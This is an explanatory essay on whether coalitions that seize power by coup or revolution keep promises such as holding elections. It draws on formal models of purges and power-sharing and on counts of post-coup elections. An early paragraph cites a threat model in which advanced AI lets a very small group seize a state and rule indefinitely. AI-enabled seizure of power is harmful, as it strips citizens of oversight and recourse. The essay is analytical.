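# Whether coalitions that seize power by force keep their founding commitments

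## What coalitions promise and how to judge whether they kept it

A seizure of power by force is the taking of control of a state by coup, revolution or armed victory, outside the state's legal rules of succession. The people and organisations that carry it out together form a founding coalition, which usually states its purpose publicly. *Coups, Justification, and Democracy* (Yukawa, Kushima and Hidaka, 2019) found such statements for all but seven of the 106 successful coups between 1975 and 2014. These statements often contain promises, for example to hold elections, respect a constitution or redistribute land. A founding commitment is a public or written promise that the coalition makes before taking power or just afterwards.

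Famous cases are a poor guide to how often coalitions that seize power keep their promises. George Washington resigned his command in 1783 and went home. Napoleon Bonaparte swore loyalty to the French Republic after his coup in 1799 and crowned himself emperor five years later. Both men are famous largely because of how their stories ended, while most coalitions that seized power, and the promises they made, are obscure.

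Writers on artificial intelligence have recently become interested in this question. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that advanced AI could let one person or a very small group take over a state, rule without human supporters afterwards, and perhaps stay in power indefinitely. If that is right, outsiders might have little to rely on except the group's own promises, and the obvious way to judge how reliable such promises are is to study earlier coalitions.

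### Ways of taking power

In a coup, the attackers come from inside the state. Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, count an event as a coup attempt when soldiers or other members of the state elite illegally and openly try to remove the chief executive, whether or not anyone dies. The attempt succeeds if they hold power for at least seven days. The definition excludes the Tanzanian army's removal of Idi Amin from Uganda in 1979, because the attackers were foreign, and the Salvadoran guerrillas' 1981 offensive, because no part of the government joined them.

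The coalition behind a coup often includes civilians as well as officers. The Baker Institute's *Civilian Support for Military Coups Isn't a Bug — It's a Feature* describes civilian backing as a common and perhaps critical part of coup politics. Politicians who help make a coup usually have no troops of their own, so they cannot respond with force if the officers later change their minds.

A revolution comes from outside the state. In *A Theory of Revolutionary Durability*, Levitsky and Way set four conditions for a social revolution: a mass-based movement leads it, the movement overthrows the old regime violently, the old army and police collapse, and the new rulers try to remake society by force. They find twenty such regimes since 1900. Other scholars use "revolution" for almost any irregular change of regime that a popular movement brings about, including the fall of Ferdinand Marcos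 in the Philippines in 1986. The stricter definition is more useful for a study of promises because it picks out governments that set out to change society as well as replace its rulers.

Rebels can also win a war and leave the social order largely unchanged. Levitsky and Way count contemporary Uganda and Ethiopia as examples.

*Power Grabs from the Top* (Goldsmith 2024) defines a self-coup as a rapid, illegal power grab by a sitting national leader against the institutions that check the leader's authority. It verifies 147 cases between 1950 and 2022, including one by Alberto Fujimori, the elected president of Peru, in 1992. Because the leader is already in office, the promises to judge are usually either older ones, such as an oath to uphold the constitution, or assurances that the extra powers are temporary.

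### Four kinds of promise

A promise to leave commits the coalition to hold elections or hand over power by some date. The officers who took over Guinea-Bissau in November 2025 promised to do so within a year. *On Democratic Backsliding* (Bermeo, 2016) uses the term "promissory coup" for a coup against an elected government whose leaders publicly promise elections and a return to democracy.

A promise about rules concerns a constitution, courts, civil liberties or limits on office. The leaders of the 2005 coup in Mauritania, for instance, barred members of the military from standing in the elections that followed.

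The winners promise one another a share of power. In the Peshawar Accord of 1992, Afghan parties that were about to take Kabul agreed that one leader would be president for two months and another for the next four.

A policy promise is a commitment to a programme such as land reform, religious law or national independence. In July 1957, while still a guerrilla in the mountains, Fidel Castro signed a manifesto that promised land to tenant farmers.

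The same manifesto promised general elections after a year of provisional government. Castro's side won in January 1959 and passed a land reform law in May, but it never held the elections. Castro had signed both promises in the same document, so his general honesty or dishonesty cannot explain why he kept one and not the other. What he had to do to keep each promise can explain the difference. Land reform used the power he had just won and gave many peasants a reason to defend the new government, while a free election would have put that power at risk.

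Research on democratic parties helps here, though elected governments face voters again and juntas may not. *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges* (Thomson, Royed and colleagues, 2016) compared pledges with results in twelve democracies and found that parties governing alone kept more of their pledges than parties in coalition governments. British governments, all single-party with a majority, at least partly kept 86 percent. Rulers who face few constraints are well placed to carry out a programme. But promises to leave power or abide by rules would constrain them, and the more complete their victory, the fewer people remain who could insist that they keep those promises.

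Promises can also conflict. Levitsky and Way argue that trying to remake society attacks the vital interests of powerful groups, and that overcoming their resistance takes more coercion than liberal democracy allows. All twenty revolutionary regimes in their study were authoritarian at the start. On this argument, a coalition that has promised both a new society and full civil liberties will probably have to break one promise to keep the other.

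### Four tests

Judging a promise starts with asking whether it was specific enough to break. Thomson and colleagues count a statement as a pledge only if evidence could later show whether the promised thing happened, which excludes statements like "We support fair treatment for all." Identifying pledges is harder than judging whether they were kept. When nine researchers read part of the same manifesto, pairs of them agreed on average 74 percent of the time about which statements were pledges, whereas researchers who judged whether parties had fulfilled a set of pledges agreed 93 percent of the time. Pledges may well be harder to identify in takeover statements than in manifestos, since a junta can promise elections "when conditions allow" and then decide for itself what those conditions are.

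If the promise was specific, the next questions are whether the coalition kept it on time, whether the people who relied on it got what the words led them to expect, and whether the rulers had to give up anything to keep it.

Promises to change nothing are easy to keep, so keeping them is weak evidence that a government is reliable. In the preprint of their study, Thomson and colleagues report separately on pledges to leave some existing arrangement as it was. Governing parties at least partly kept 671 of 755 of these, or 89 percent. For all their other pledges, the figure works out at about 56 percent. Officers who promise to defend the borders and preserve the army's honour likewise deserve little credit for doing so. Counting such promises together with promises to give up office would make the officers look more reliable than they are.

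A coalition can pass one test of a promise and fail others. Suppose, as an invented example, that a general seizes power in January and promises a presidential election within twelve months. The country votes in November, but by then he has jailed his main opponent and closed the only independent radio station, and officials announce that he has won with 91 percent. He kept a specific promise on time but broke it in substance, because the voters could not remove him, and he gave up nothing by holding the vote. Now suppose that he puts the vote off for a year, then holds an honest one, loses, and returns to the barracks. Most of his citizens would prefer this later election, although it fails the test of time and passes the other two.

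Some cases are harder to judge. Yahya Jammeh, an officer who overthrew the elected government of the Gambia in 1994, organised what Bermeo calls sham elections in 1996 and 1997. In 2001 he won again, with 53 percent, in a vote that observers from the European Union and the Commonwealth judged free and fair. A researcher who asks only whether an election followed the coup would mark the promise as kept in 1996. A stricter researcher would not do so until 2001, and might still question how much Jammeh had risked in that vote, since he had controlled the state for seven years.

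The coalition that removed Thai Prime Minister Thaksin Shinawatra in 2006 held free elections in December 2007 and let his allies return to power through them, which satisfies the tests of substance and cost. In May 2014 the military seized power again. Whether that cancels the earlier good faith depends on how long a promise to leave is supposed to bind an army, which the coalition's promise of elections did not specify. It seems fairest to record the promise as kept and note how long the result lasted.

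The coup in Guinea-Bissau came on 26 November 2025, the day before officials were due to announce provisional results from that month's elections. The junta promised civilian rule after a year, with a vote on 6 December 2026. On the first anniversary of the coup, it issued a decree that moved the vote to 26 November 2028 and, according to allAfrica's *Guinée Bissau* (2026), cited a lack of technical, material and financial means. *Guinea-Bissau's military junta postpones elections until 2028* (Sambu, 2026) reports that the prime minister had warned in October that conditions were not in place. The junta has broken its commitment to a specific date, but nobody can yet judge whether it will restore civilian rule.

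### Choosing the cases

Selection on the outcome means choosing cases because of how they ended. A collection of betrayed revolutions has a betrayal rate of 100 percent, whatever the true rate is. Such a collection is also misleading about what causes betrayal.

Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, tested the claim that controlling labour helps an economy grow. Many scholars had reached this conclusion by studying the fastest-growing countries, most often Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, whose governments all tightly controlled labour. Geddes scored each country from 1 to 4 on labour repression and compared the scores with growth in income per head from 1960 to 1982. Among East Asian countries the two did seem to go together, with differences in repression accounting for 56 percent of the differences in growth. In a much larger set of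 developing countries that included slow growers, the figure was 7 percent and the slope was slightly negative. Many governments had repressed labour and seen little growth. Geddes argued that the successful cases had never supported the scholars' conclusion, though she did not claim that repression has no effect, since a simple comparison of two variables cannot establish that.

Studying only coalitions that broke their promises can't show which early features are warning signs. Even if a dozen revolutions that ended in dictatorship all had a secret police force early on, we would need to know whether coalitions that kept their promises had one too before treating it as a warning sign.

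The remedy is to choose cases by what the coalition promised. The supplemental material to Bermeo's *On Democratic Backsliding* sorts coups in democracies between 1946 and 2014 by whether the coup makers' formal takeover statement promised elections and an eventual return to democracy. The list therefore includes promises that turned out well or badly, as well as coups whose makers made no such promise.

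Levitsky and Way's list of revolutionary regimes needs more care, because it leaves out governments that never began a radical transformation. That is reasonable for their purpose, which is to explain how long such regimes survive, but a count of kept promises based on the list would miss rebels who promised a new society and dropped the idea once they took power. They did guard against a different bias. In case their main source had missed revolutions that collapsed within months, they also checked 219 autocratic leaders who had lasted less than a year, and added Finland in 1918 and Hungary in 1919.

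Single cases still have value. Collier and Mahoney, in *Insights and Pitfalls*, argue that even researchers with no interest in generalising should worry about selection bias, but they add that critics of case studies sometimes get sidetracked by disputes over what the outcome is and which cases belong in the comparison. Unlike a table of coups, a close history can show step by step how a coalition broke a particular promise, though not how often coalitions do so.

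### Three routes to a broken promise

Some promises are insincere from the start. When Hussain Muhammad Ershad took power in Bangladesh in 1982, he was reacting to the president's decision to reduce the army's authority, according to Yukawa and colleagues, but that grievance was not among the coup's public justifications. Promising an early exit also has practical benefits, and an officer who intends to stay gains as much from them as one who intends to leave. In *Our rule is only temporary*, Yukawa, Fujita and colleagues (2023) compared coups with and without a proclamation that military rule would be temporary. They found that the proclamation reduced protests at home and hostile reactions abroad, but only after the Cold War.

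Some coup makers may mean what they promise. In *The Democratic Coup d'Etat*, Varol (2012) criticises legal scholars for treating every coup as the work of power-hungry officers who want to rule indefinitely. Powell and Thyne consider coup makers' real motives almost impossible to establish, because nearly all of them talk about democracy and freedom.

Other coalitions mean what they promise but give way under pressure. War breaks out, money runs short, or the rulers begin to fear that they will be jailed if they leave office. Pressure can also favour keeping a promise. The officers who took power in Sudan in 1985 pledged to hand over to civilians by April 1986. Some people in the government opposed an election, but public protests were growing, and the ruling council held the vote and transferred power as promised.

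A promise can also fail because the people who made it lose power. In another version of the invented general's story, he fully intends to hold his election, but in August his colleagues, who never liked the idea, arrest him and cancel it. Nobody has lied or changed their mind. Power within the coalition has shifted to people who do not regard his promise as theirs.

A coalition may miss its promised election date because its leaders never meant to hold the vote, because they lacked the means, or because the people who made the promise were removed from power. The public sees the same result in each case. The Guinea-Bissau decree cited missing funds and equipment, as an honest government short of money would, but a dishonest one would say the same. Better evidence is whether the rulers prepared before the deadline, for example by drawing up a voter register and setting aside a budget, and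 whether the people who made the promise were still on the ruling council when the deadline came. If insincerity is the usual cause, outsiders assessing future promises should study the character and motives of the people making them. If founders are usually removed, their sincerity offers little protection, and it would be more useful to ask who else in the coalition has soldiers.

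## Models of why winners break their promises

A commitment problem arises when a promise, even a sincere one, is not believable because the person who made it will later gain by breaking it and nobody can stop him. Suppose that a general who is planning a coup promises the defence ministry to the commander of an armoured brigade, and means it. On the day of the coup he needs the brigade. A month later the old government is gone, and he would rather give the ministry to a cousin who has no troops. The commander cannot enforce the promise in court because the general now appoints the judges.

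The commander may foresee this and stay in his barracks when the leader tries to seize power. The problem therefore hurts leaders as well as their allies, and a leader who could bind himself to his promises would often win power more easily.

### Before and after victory

Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik (2016), in *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics*, find the same problem in many other bargains. A ruler offers the army money and privileges for putting down a revolt, then has less reason to provide them once the revolt is over. An elite redistributes wealth under threat of revolution, then takes it back once the threat passes. Dictatorships have no equivalent of the independent high courts that can enforce some commitments in democracies. The review cites Svolik's finding that about two-thirds of leadership changes in dictatorships between 1946 and 2008 violated official rules or established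 conventions.

*The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (Myerson 2008) explains why a ruler needs his allies less after victory, even though he still has a country to control. In its example, two peasants reach the same ripe field. If both claim the harvest, they fight and both lose. If one gives way, he gets nothing and the other gets the crop. Once everyone recognises a ruler, he can name the peasant who may harvest, and both obey because each expects the other to. The ruler can charge for such decisions and live on the proceeds without sending soldiers to the field, so he needs armed supporters only when a challenger appears.

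A winner has even less reason to keep his promises to allies he can easily replace. Gehlbach and colleagues simplify the selectorate theory of Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. In their version, a challenger needs the support of some members of a larger pool. After he wins, he learns whom he likes best and keeps only those people. If he needs ten supporters from a pool of two hundred, someone who backs him beforehand has a one in twenty chance of being kept. His promises are worth correspondingly little, so the sitting ruler can keep his own supporters loyal with small rewards.

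### A purge that the victims tolerate

Sudduth (2016), in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships*, asks when a ruler can openly turn on powerful allies without provoking a coup. The game has two players, a dictator and an elite made up of the officers and other people in key positions who have access to armed force. The prize is worth 1 in total, and both players know all the numbers.

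| Symbol | Meaning | Value in this example |
|---|---|---|
| p1 | chance that a coup would succeed in period 1 | 0.2 |
| p2 | chance that a coup would succeed in period 2 if there had been no purge | 0.5 |
| π | what the winner gets if there is a coup attempt (less than 1, because fighting is wasteful) | 0.8 |
| c | how hard the dictator purges in period 1 (0 means no purge) | the dictator chooses |
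| k | what a purge costs the dictator | below 0.24 |
| x | the share that the dictator offers the elite in period 2 | the dictator chooses |

In period 1 the dictator chooses c. The elite sees his choice and either launches a coup, which ends the game, or waits. If it waits, the purge takes effect and cuts the elite's chance of a successful coup in period 2 from p2 to p2/(1 + c). Sudduth builds in this delay, arguing that dismissed officers keep their influence over their followers for a while. In period 2 the dictator offers x, and the elite either accepts or launches a coup.

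The game can be solved by working backward from the end. Without a purge, a coup in period 2 would be worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 to the elite, so the dictator has to offer 0.40 and keeps 0.60. With a purge of 1.5, the elite's chance of success falls to 0.5/2.5 = 0.2 and a coup is worth 0.16, so the dictator can offer 0.16 and keep 0.84, less the cost of the purge.

The elite can foresee this in period 1, but it waits because an immediate coup would be worth only 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, exactly what it will get by waiting. If the purge were harsher, the elite would do better to fight at once. At c = 4, for example, its future chance would fall to 0.1 and its future share to 0.08. The dictator therefore purges as hard as the elite will tolerate, which is c = p2/p1 − 1, or 1.5 here. He gains 0.24 by doing so, so the cost has to be below that figure.

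The elite still gets as much as it could have taken by force in period 1, but it loses the benefit of its own recovery. If the dictator had promised his allies a share of 0.40, matching their normal strength, he could break that promise while they were weak, and they would have no good response.

Swapping the two chances reverses the result. If p1 is 0.5 and p2 is 0.2, an immediate coup is worth 0.40 and waiting is worth at most 0.16, so the elite strikes even without a purge, and the dictator gains nothing from a purge. Rulers who dismiss a rival at the height of his strength do risk an immediate coup. In 1999 Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, dismissed the army chief, Pervez Musharraf, and within 17 hours the army had arrested Sharif and taken over key state buildings.

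Sudduth assumes, rather than derives from the game, that the elite is weak just after a coup. This is because joining a plot is safe only if enough others join, and officers hide their opinions. A successful coup shows everyone that, for now, enough armed people support the new ruler, so waverers stay out of any plot against him. As that information goes out of date, the elite regains its ability to organise. A few months after Gaafar Nimeiry took power in Sudan in 1969, he dismissed three of the officers who had put him there. One of them, Major el Atta, organised a coup, but other officers refused to join and Nimeiry had him executed.

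On Sudduth's account, new rulers purge because they are temporarily safe, whereas other scholars have argued that they do so because they are in danger. If Sudduth is right, coalition members are least able to hold their leader to promises in the weeks after a takeover, which is when coalitions make many of them.

### Coalitions of three and four

Sudduth treats the elite as a single actor, which leaves out a question that matters a great deal to its members, namely who will be removed. *Coalition Formation in Political Games* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2006) models a group with no enforceable contracts, in which any set of members can eliminate the rest if its combined power is greater. When the eliminations stop, the survivors divide a fixed prize in proportion to their power. Gehlbach and colleagues set out the rules and work through a small example. Because survivors cannot commit to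 stopping, anyone who helps remove a colleague has to consider who will be removed next.

A coalition of two unequal members never lasts, because the stronger removes the weaker and takes everything. Suppose instead there are three members, A, B and C, with power 3, 4 and 5. C alone cannot remove the other two, who have a combined power of 7. Any two could remove the third, but the stronger would then remove the weaker, so the weaker refuses to help. All three survive, with 25, 33 and 42 percent of the prize, although none of them trusts the others and no court protects them.

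If D, with power 10, is added to the group, A, B and C will remove D. D is by far the strongest, but the other three have 12 between them. They also know that they would be safe as a trio once D is gone, and each would then have a larger share. Any of them who sided with D instead would be eliminated afterwards, since D is stronger than any two of them combined.

Acemoglu and colleagues suggest Lavrentiy Beria, the Soviet security chief, as a real example of D. The other leaders eliminated him after Stalin died in 1953. Gehlbach and colleagues point out that the coalition would have been stable with a fifth member of power 20, in Stalin's position. The other four could overpower the fifth member together, but D refuses to help because he would be the next victim. A, B and C refuse to help the fifth member remove D, because the fifth member would then outweigh the three of them. One man's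 death can therefore make a colleague's position untenable even if no one's loyalties have changed.

Small changes in strength can also change who gets removed. By the same rules, if C's power rises from 5 to 8, A and B are no longer safe in a coalition with only C, so the plot against D collapses. A, C and D then remove B, even though B has done nothing. A promise to share power can hold among purely self-interested people, but it depends on a balance of power that a single promotion or a new regiment might upset.

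The example shows what is possible better than it explains particular purges. Nobody measured Beria's power before his fall, and a historian who knows the outcome can usually choose power values that fit it. Acemoglu and colleagues make one prediction that doesn't depend on such values, which is that three-person juntas should be more common than two-person ones.

### Power grabs too small to punish

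*Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* (Svolik 2009) models a dictator whose allies cannot see what he is doing. He can use his position to gain power at their expense, and their only defence is the threat of a coup, which is dangerous and may fail.

A ruler might send a garrison commander abroad as an ambassador and call the move routine. It may well be. His allies would be reckless to risk their lives over one ambiguous transfer, so they let it pass. But if it was a power grab, he is now somewhat stronger and a coup is somewhat less likely to succeed, which makes the next transfer safer for him. Over a series of such transfers, the allies may lose everything they were promised even if they acted sensibly each time. Svolik distinguishes contested dictatorships, in which the allies can still credibly threaten the ruler, from established ones, in which he has gathered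 so much power that they no longer can. Established dictatorship is personalist rule, meaning rule by one leader whom no party, junta or council can restrain.

Sudduth disagrees with Svolik about how often dictators' power grabs happen in secret. In Svolik's model, a dictator whose every move was visible would be deterred from any power grab. Yet Saddam Hussein typically had the names of officers suspected of disloyalty read out in front of their colleagues, and Kim Jong-un dismissed his uncle, Chang Song-thaek, at a party meeting. Sudduth accepts that secrecy explains some cases. The two accounts could both be right about different stages of the same regime, with open purges just after the takeover and quieter encroachment later. Allies can protect themselves by watching the ruler more closely if secrecy is the main cause, but this will not help them much if the main cause is that they are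 temporarily too weak to resist.

### Why a leader might want a council that can depose him

In Myerson's model, a leader who wants power needs supporters, called captains, who will fight only if they expect him to pay them afterwards. How much he can credibly promise depends on what happens when he cheats one of them.

An absolute leader deals with each captain separately, so if he cheats one, he loses only that captain's support because the others never find out. Under what Myerson calls a weak court, the captains meet and talk, so if the leader cheats one, they all refuse to fight for him when the next challenger comes. A strong court can also depose him immediately.

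Myerson's numerical example shows how much the last difference matters. Suppose the state yields 90 a year, a challenger arrives every five years on average, and future income is discounted at 5 percent a year. Each side brings 30 captains to a battle, and fighting costs each captain 5. Each captain then needs 2.5 a year to make the risk worthwhile, or 75 for all thirty, which leaves the leader with 15. When no challenger is in sight, keeping this bargain is worth 100 to the leader over time, while paying nobody and keeping the full 90 until a challenger throws him out is worth 360. With a weak court he would cheat, so the captains would never join him. With a strong court the captains can believe him, because he would fall at once if he cheated and so would gain nothing by it.

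A leader who faces only small rivals can recruit supporters without a strong court. In this example, an absolute leader can recruit them as long as his rivals have no more than about 12 captains. The limit rises to about 16 for a leader with a weak court and to 38 for one with a strong court. Competition for power therefore favours leaders whose supporters can remove them.

How much a leader can credibly promise also depends on how often he is challenged. In Myerson's model, when the two sides are evenly matched, a leader with a weak court can credibly pay out at most 40 percent of his revenue if a challenger comes every five years, but only about 8 percent if one comes every hundred years. With a strong court, the equilibrium share falls much less, from 83 to about 77 percent. This is because supporters in a weak court can punish a ruler only by deserting him in a crisis, which is little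 threat if he expects none, while those in a strong court can dismiss him at any time.

The essential part of the arrangement is therefore the power to depose the leader, and a ruler can set up a council without granting that power. Meng, in *Accessing the State*, argues that institutions constrain leaders only when they give other members of the elite access to the state, which strengthens potential challengers. Boix and Svolik (2009) likewise find that councils and parties restrain a ruler only while his allies can credibly threaten rebellion. In a simplified version of Myerson's model, Gehlbach and colleagues show that a council helps only leaders of middling strength. A weak leader needs every ally too much to cheat any of them. Allies will support a very strong leader however he has treated their colleagues, so meeting in a council gives them no way to restrain him.

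Even a strong court protects only the people its members regard as their own. Myerson accepts that a leader may cheat outsiders without losing the trust of anyone at court. But if he repeatedly declared that he would obey a constitution while recruiting his supporters, they may react to a violation as if he had cheated one of them, because it suggests that his promises to them are worthless too. On this view, a promise of elections can hold even if voters cannot enforce it, provided that the ruler's officers would see a cancelled election as a threat to themselves.

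Stalin is hard to reconcile with Myerson's model, since he had many of his own supporters killed and still died in office. Myerson replies that an established tyrant can spread enough suspicion to stop anyone from organising against him, and that Stalin's early supporters must have misjudged him, because they would not have helped him rise if they had expected such treatment. Myerson regards such tyrannies as exceptional. But if supporters can misjudge a leader that badly, the model is less useful for explaining which promises they actually believe than for working out which ones they should.

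### Public rules and deadlines

Citizens who want to hold a ruler to a promise face the same problem as the members of a council, but a council has perhaps a dozen people, who can meet in one room. A protest by half a million people may succeed where one by five hundred ends in arrests, so each person wants to know what the others will do. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 1997) treats the defence of rights as a coordination problem of this kind. Rulers respect limits on their power only when it is in their interest, which requires citizens to react together. Citizens often don't, partly because an abuse that harms one group may benefit another.

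Clear public rules can help by settling in advance what counts as a violation. In *Self-Enforcing Democracy* (Fearon, 2011), citizens have different impressions of how well the government is performing, which makes it hard for them to threaten a protest together. A known election schedule gives them a shared signal, because everyone can see when a scheduled election isn't held and knows that everyone else can see it too.

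Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, extend the argument to law in general. In their model, ordinary people enforce the rules themselves, for instance by refusing to cooperate with violators. They can do so together only if the rules are clear, stable and open, and apply to everyone. On this account, whether a constitution works depends on enough people expecting one another to act on it.

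A specific promise is therefore easier for the public to enforce and for researchers to judge. When a promise is vague, citizens must each decide for themselves whether the rulers have broken it, whereas everyone could see that Guinea-Bissau's junta had moved its election date. But knowing that everyone else has seen the breach does little for people who have no means of resisting. Hadfield and Weingast also admit that they do not know how to create legal order in places that lack it, and new regimes often inherit or create such conditions.

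In later work that Gehlbach and colleagues describe, Acemoglu and colleagues model a government whose current rulers choose who will make decisions in the next period. These rulers may reject a reform that would give them better policies now, because the people it empowers could make further changes. For example, a junta might be content with an elected parliament but resist creating one because it fears the constitution that parliament would write.

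### What the models assume about motives

Rulers in these models have narrow aims. Sudduth's dictator wants resources, the members of Acemoglu and colleagues' coalitions want a larger share of the prize, and Myerson's leader wants income. Magaloni (2008), in *Credible Power-Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule*, explicitly assumes that all dictators want to stay in office and extract as much as they can from it. Egorov and Sonin (2026), in their survey *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, still treat dictators' decisions as attempts to maximise their regime's chance of survival.

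Gehlbach and colleagues argue that dictators, like democratic politicians, want to survive, advance their ideology and enjoy the material rewards of office, but face fewer constraints in pursuing these goals. Modelers can therefore explain broken promises without assuming that people who seize power are unusually wicked.

Ideology is on that list, but it fits badly into a game about dividing a prize. One ally's share of the money leaves less for the others, but allies who all want land reform can all have it, and none of them gets more of it by removing another. Shared beliefs might therefore hold a coalition together when the balance of power would not. Differences in belief might also break one apart, because allies who disagree about whether religious law should govern the country cannot easily divide the issue between them as they could oil revenue. In Sudduth's game, the dictator can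 always find a share that the elite will accept, but for some doctrines no such share exists.

The models also cannot explain a founder who wants to leave, because they assume that rulers value only income and survival. Such a ruler will not give up power to people who cannot take it from him. A theorist could add a reward for keeping one's word, or for being remembered as someone who did, but would need evidence of the founder's values from before the takeover, such as an earlier occasion when he gave up power he could have kept. Without that evidence, a researcher could set the reward after the event to fit any behaviour.

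### Predictions to check

If Sudduth is right, purges should be most common soon after a coup, become rarer with time, and reach the ruler's own supporters as well as people from the old government. If purges instead peaked when the risk of a coup was highest, that would support the older view that rulers purge out of fear.

Myerson's and Meng's arguments imply that promises to share power should last longer where other leaders control troops or important offices and have a recognised way to remove the ruler. A council whose members the ruler appoints and dismisses should make little difference, however often it meets. It is hard for researchers to separate the effect of a council from the effect of the underlying balance of power, since rulers who are already weak may be the ones who accept councils with real power.

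The argument about public rules implies that breaking a dated promise should provoke more resistance than letting a vague one lapse. Simply comparing how often the two kinds are kept would be misleading, because rulers who already intend to leave may be more willing to name a date. Dated promises could therefore be kept more often even if dates have no effect.

The assumption about motives can also be tested. The evidence against it would be a leader who gave up power when no rival, council or crowd could have punished him for keeping it. One clear case would show that such leaders exist, but outsiders deciding whether to rely on a leader's character would also need to know how common they are and whether anyone could have recognised them beforehand.

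## Counts of coup leaders' promises to give up power

In formal models, rulers rarely give up power voluntarily, but many coup leaders promise to do so. Of the promises coup leaders make, this one is the easiest to count, because takeover statements and elections both have dates. Political scientists have used these records to work out how often coup leaders promise elections, how often elections follow, and who wins.

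### How often coup makers promise elections

Bermeo found that 35 percent of successful coups against democracies were promissory before 1990, and 85 percent afterwards. A country counted as a democracy if it scored at least +6 in Polity IV, which rates governments from −10 to +10. Coup makers who promised no elections either spoke only about their grievances and the need for order, or announced that the army would remake society. Leaders of six of the fourteen coups without a promise before 1989 announced an army-led revolution of this sort, and none did afterwards.

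The article and its coding table differ slightly. The rows of Bermeo's table show eight promises among 22 coups up to 1989, or 36 percent, while the text beneath them gives seven out of 21. For the later period, the table has eleven promises among 13 coups. The article follows up twelve, apparently because it includes Fiji's 2000 coup, whose leaders made no promise according to the table. The rise in the share of coups with promises is too large for these differences to matter much, but with only 13 later cases, reclassifying one coup changes the later share by about eight percentage points.

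Bermeo thinks that coup makers now promise elections mainly to avoid or limit the aid sanctions that follow the overthrow of an elected government. This fits the comparison in *Our rule is only temporary*, which found that such promises softened reactions at home and abroad only after the Cold War. During the Cold War, foreign governments often cared more about which side a junta was on than about when it would hold elections. The comparison can't fully separate the effect of the promise from the circumstances of the coup, because officers who overthrow a hated president may find it easier both to promise elections and to avoid protests.

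If promising elections benefits coup leaders, those who intend to stay will promise them too, and the promise becomes less informative. Suppose half of all coup leaders intend to leave, and everyone in that half promises elections. If one in ten of those who intend to stay also promises them, 91 percent of the promises are sincere. If seven in ten do, 85 percent of all coup leaders promise elections, as in Bermeo's later period, but only 59 percent of the promises are sincere. An outsider then learns little from hearing the promise. Nobody can do this calculation with real figures, because the counts record what coup leaders said and did, which does not reveal what they intended at the time.

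Bermeo follows up only on promises made between 1990 and 2012, so her figures cannot show whether coup leaders have become more or less likely to keep their word. Leaders kept some earlier promises and broke others. General Ne Win took over Burma in 1958, held an election in 1960 and handed power to the winner, then seized it again in 1962 without promising another vote. General Zia-ul-Haq promised Pakistan an election within 90 days in 1977, but he was still in power when he died in 1988.

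### What followed twelve promises

Eleven of the twelve coups that Bermeo followed led to elections. The exception was Haiti, where the officers who overthrew President Jean-Bertrand Aristide in 1991 never held the vote they had promised, and an international intervention returned him to office in 1994.

The delays varied widely. Honduras voted five months after its 2009 coup, while Madagascar took more than four years after its coup that year. The Gambia, Pakistan and Fiji each took more than six years, after coups in 1994, 1999 and 2006. Bermeo evidently measures the delay to the first vote she considers competitive, since Jammeh held a sham election in the Gambia just two years after his coup.

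The coup makers or their favoured candidates won half of the elections that Western observers rated acceptable. In Fiji, Frank Bainimarama led the 2006 coup, ruled by decree for over seven years and then won 59 percent of the vote. In Madagascar, both the coup leader and the president he had overthrown were ineligible, so each side ran a substitute, and the coup leader's candidate won with 54 percent. A victory for the coup side does not prove that the vote was unfair, because some coups are popular. But these rulers had run the state for years before the elections, and they ended up giving up very little by holding them.

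Opponents of the coup won elections in Lesotho, Niger, Pakistan, Thailand and Guinea-Bissau. These look like the clearest cases of a promise kept, though Niger is doubtful. Ibrahim Baré Maïnassara, who led the 1996 coup there, stayed in power until soldiers killed him in another coup in 1999. The competitive election came after his death. If Bermeo means this election, it took place because other officers removed the man who had promised it.

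Most of these coup makers had also promised that democracy would be better than before. Political and civil rights improved substantially only in Lesotho. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates countries' freedom, moved it from Partly Free to Free in 2003, nine years after the coup. No country where the coup makers' side won had regained its earlier level of freedom when Bermeo wrote, although she thought it was too early to judge Fiji.

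On Bermeo's evidence, coup makers kept 92 percent of their promises if any competitive election is enough, 42 percent if the coup's opponents had to win it, and 8 percent if democracy had to improve. Requiring the opponents to win is too strict as a general test, but their winning does show that the rulers were willing to lose. Bermeo concludes that the expectations such coups raise "are nearly always dashed", which is true of expectations of better democracy but not of expectations of an election.

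### Elections after coups of every kind

Goemans and Marinov (2011), in *Electoral Reversals*, counted successful coups against dictatorships as well as democracies, whether or not the leaders had promised anything, and measured how often a competitive election followed within five years. One did after 25 percent of the 167 coups between 1960 and 1990, and after 74 percent of the 43 between 1991 and 2004. A later version of the paper, described in The Monkey Cage's *Coups and Democracy* (2012), puts the figure for the later period at two-thirds.

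They define a competitive election fairly broadly. The law has to allow opposition and more than one party, and the ruler's own office has to be up for election, but the vote need not be fair. They therefore list the Gambia's 1994 coup among those that led to an election within five years, while Bermeo puts the wait at more than six years.

Goemans and Marinov found that the coup leader was out of power after 76 percent of the post-Cold War elections for which they had this information, and that international observers judged 82 percent of the elections they monitored to be free and fair. The first figure looks much better than Bermeo's finding that the coup side won half the time, but it counts an election won by the leader's chosen successor as a departure. It also rests on just 29 elections, some of which followed coups against dictators.

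They explain the change with a simple model of a plotter's choices. If he takes power and tries to stay without an election, he succeeds with probability β. Success is worth 1 to him and failure 0. If he holds an election, he gets the policies wanted by the median voter, the voter in the middle of the range of opinion, and these are worth t to him. He holds an election only if t is greater than β.

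Suppose an election is worth 0.5 to a coup leader and he has a 70 percent chance of holding on to power without one. He will choose to stay in power without an election. If foreign donors then threaten to cut off money he needs to pay his troops, his chance of holding on might fall to 40 percent, and he will prefer an election.

The same pressure also deters some coups. An attempt with a 60 percent chance of success is worth 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 to a plotter who expects to stay in power, but only 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 to one who expects to have to hold an election. A plotter who gets 0.35 from the existing government would have acted before, but not now. One who gets only 0.20 still acts, because he gains even if he has to hold an election. Part of the rise from 25 to 74 percent may therefore come from a change in who attempts coups, rather than from the same sort of people behaving better.

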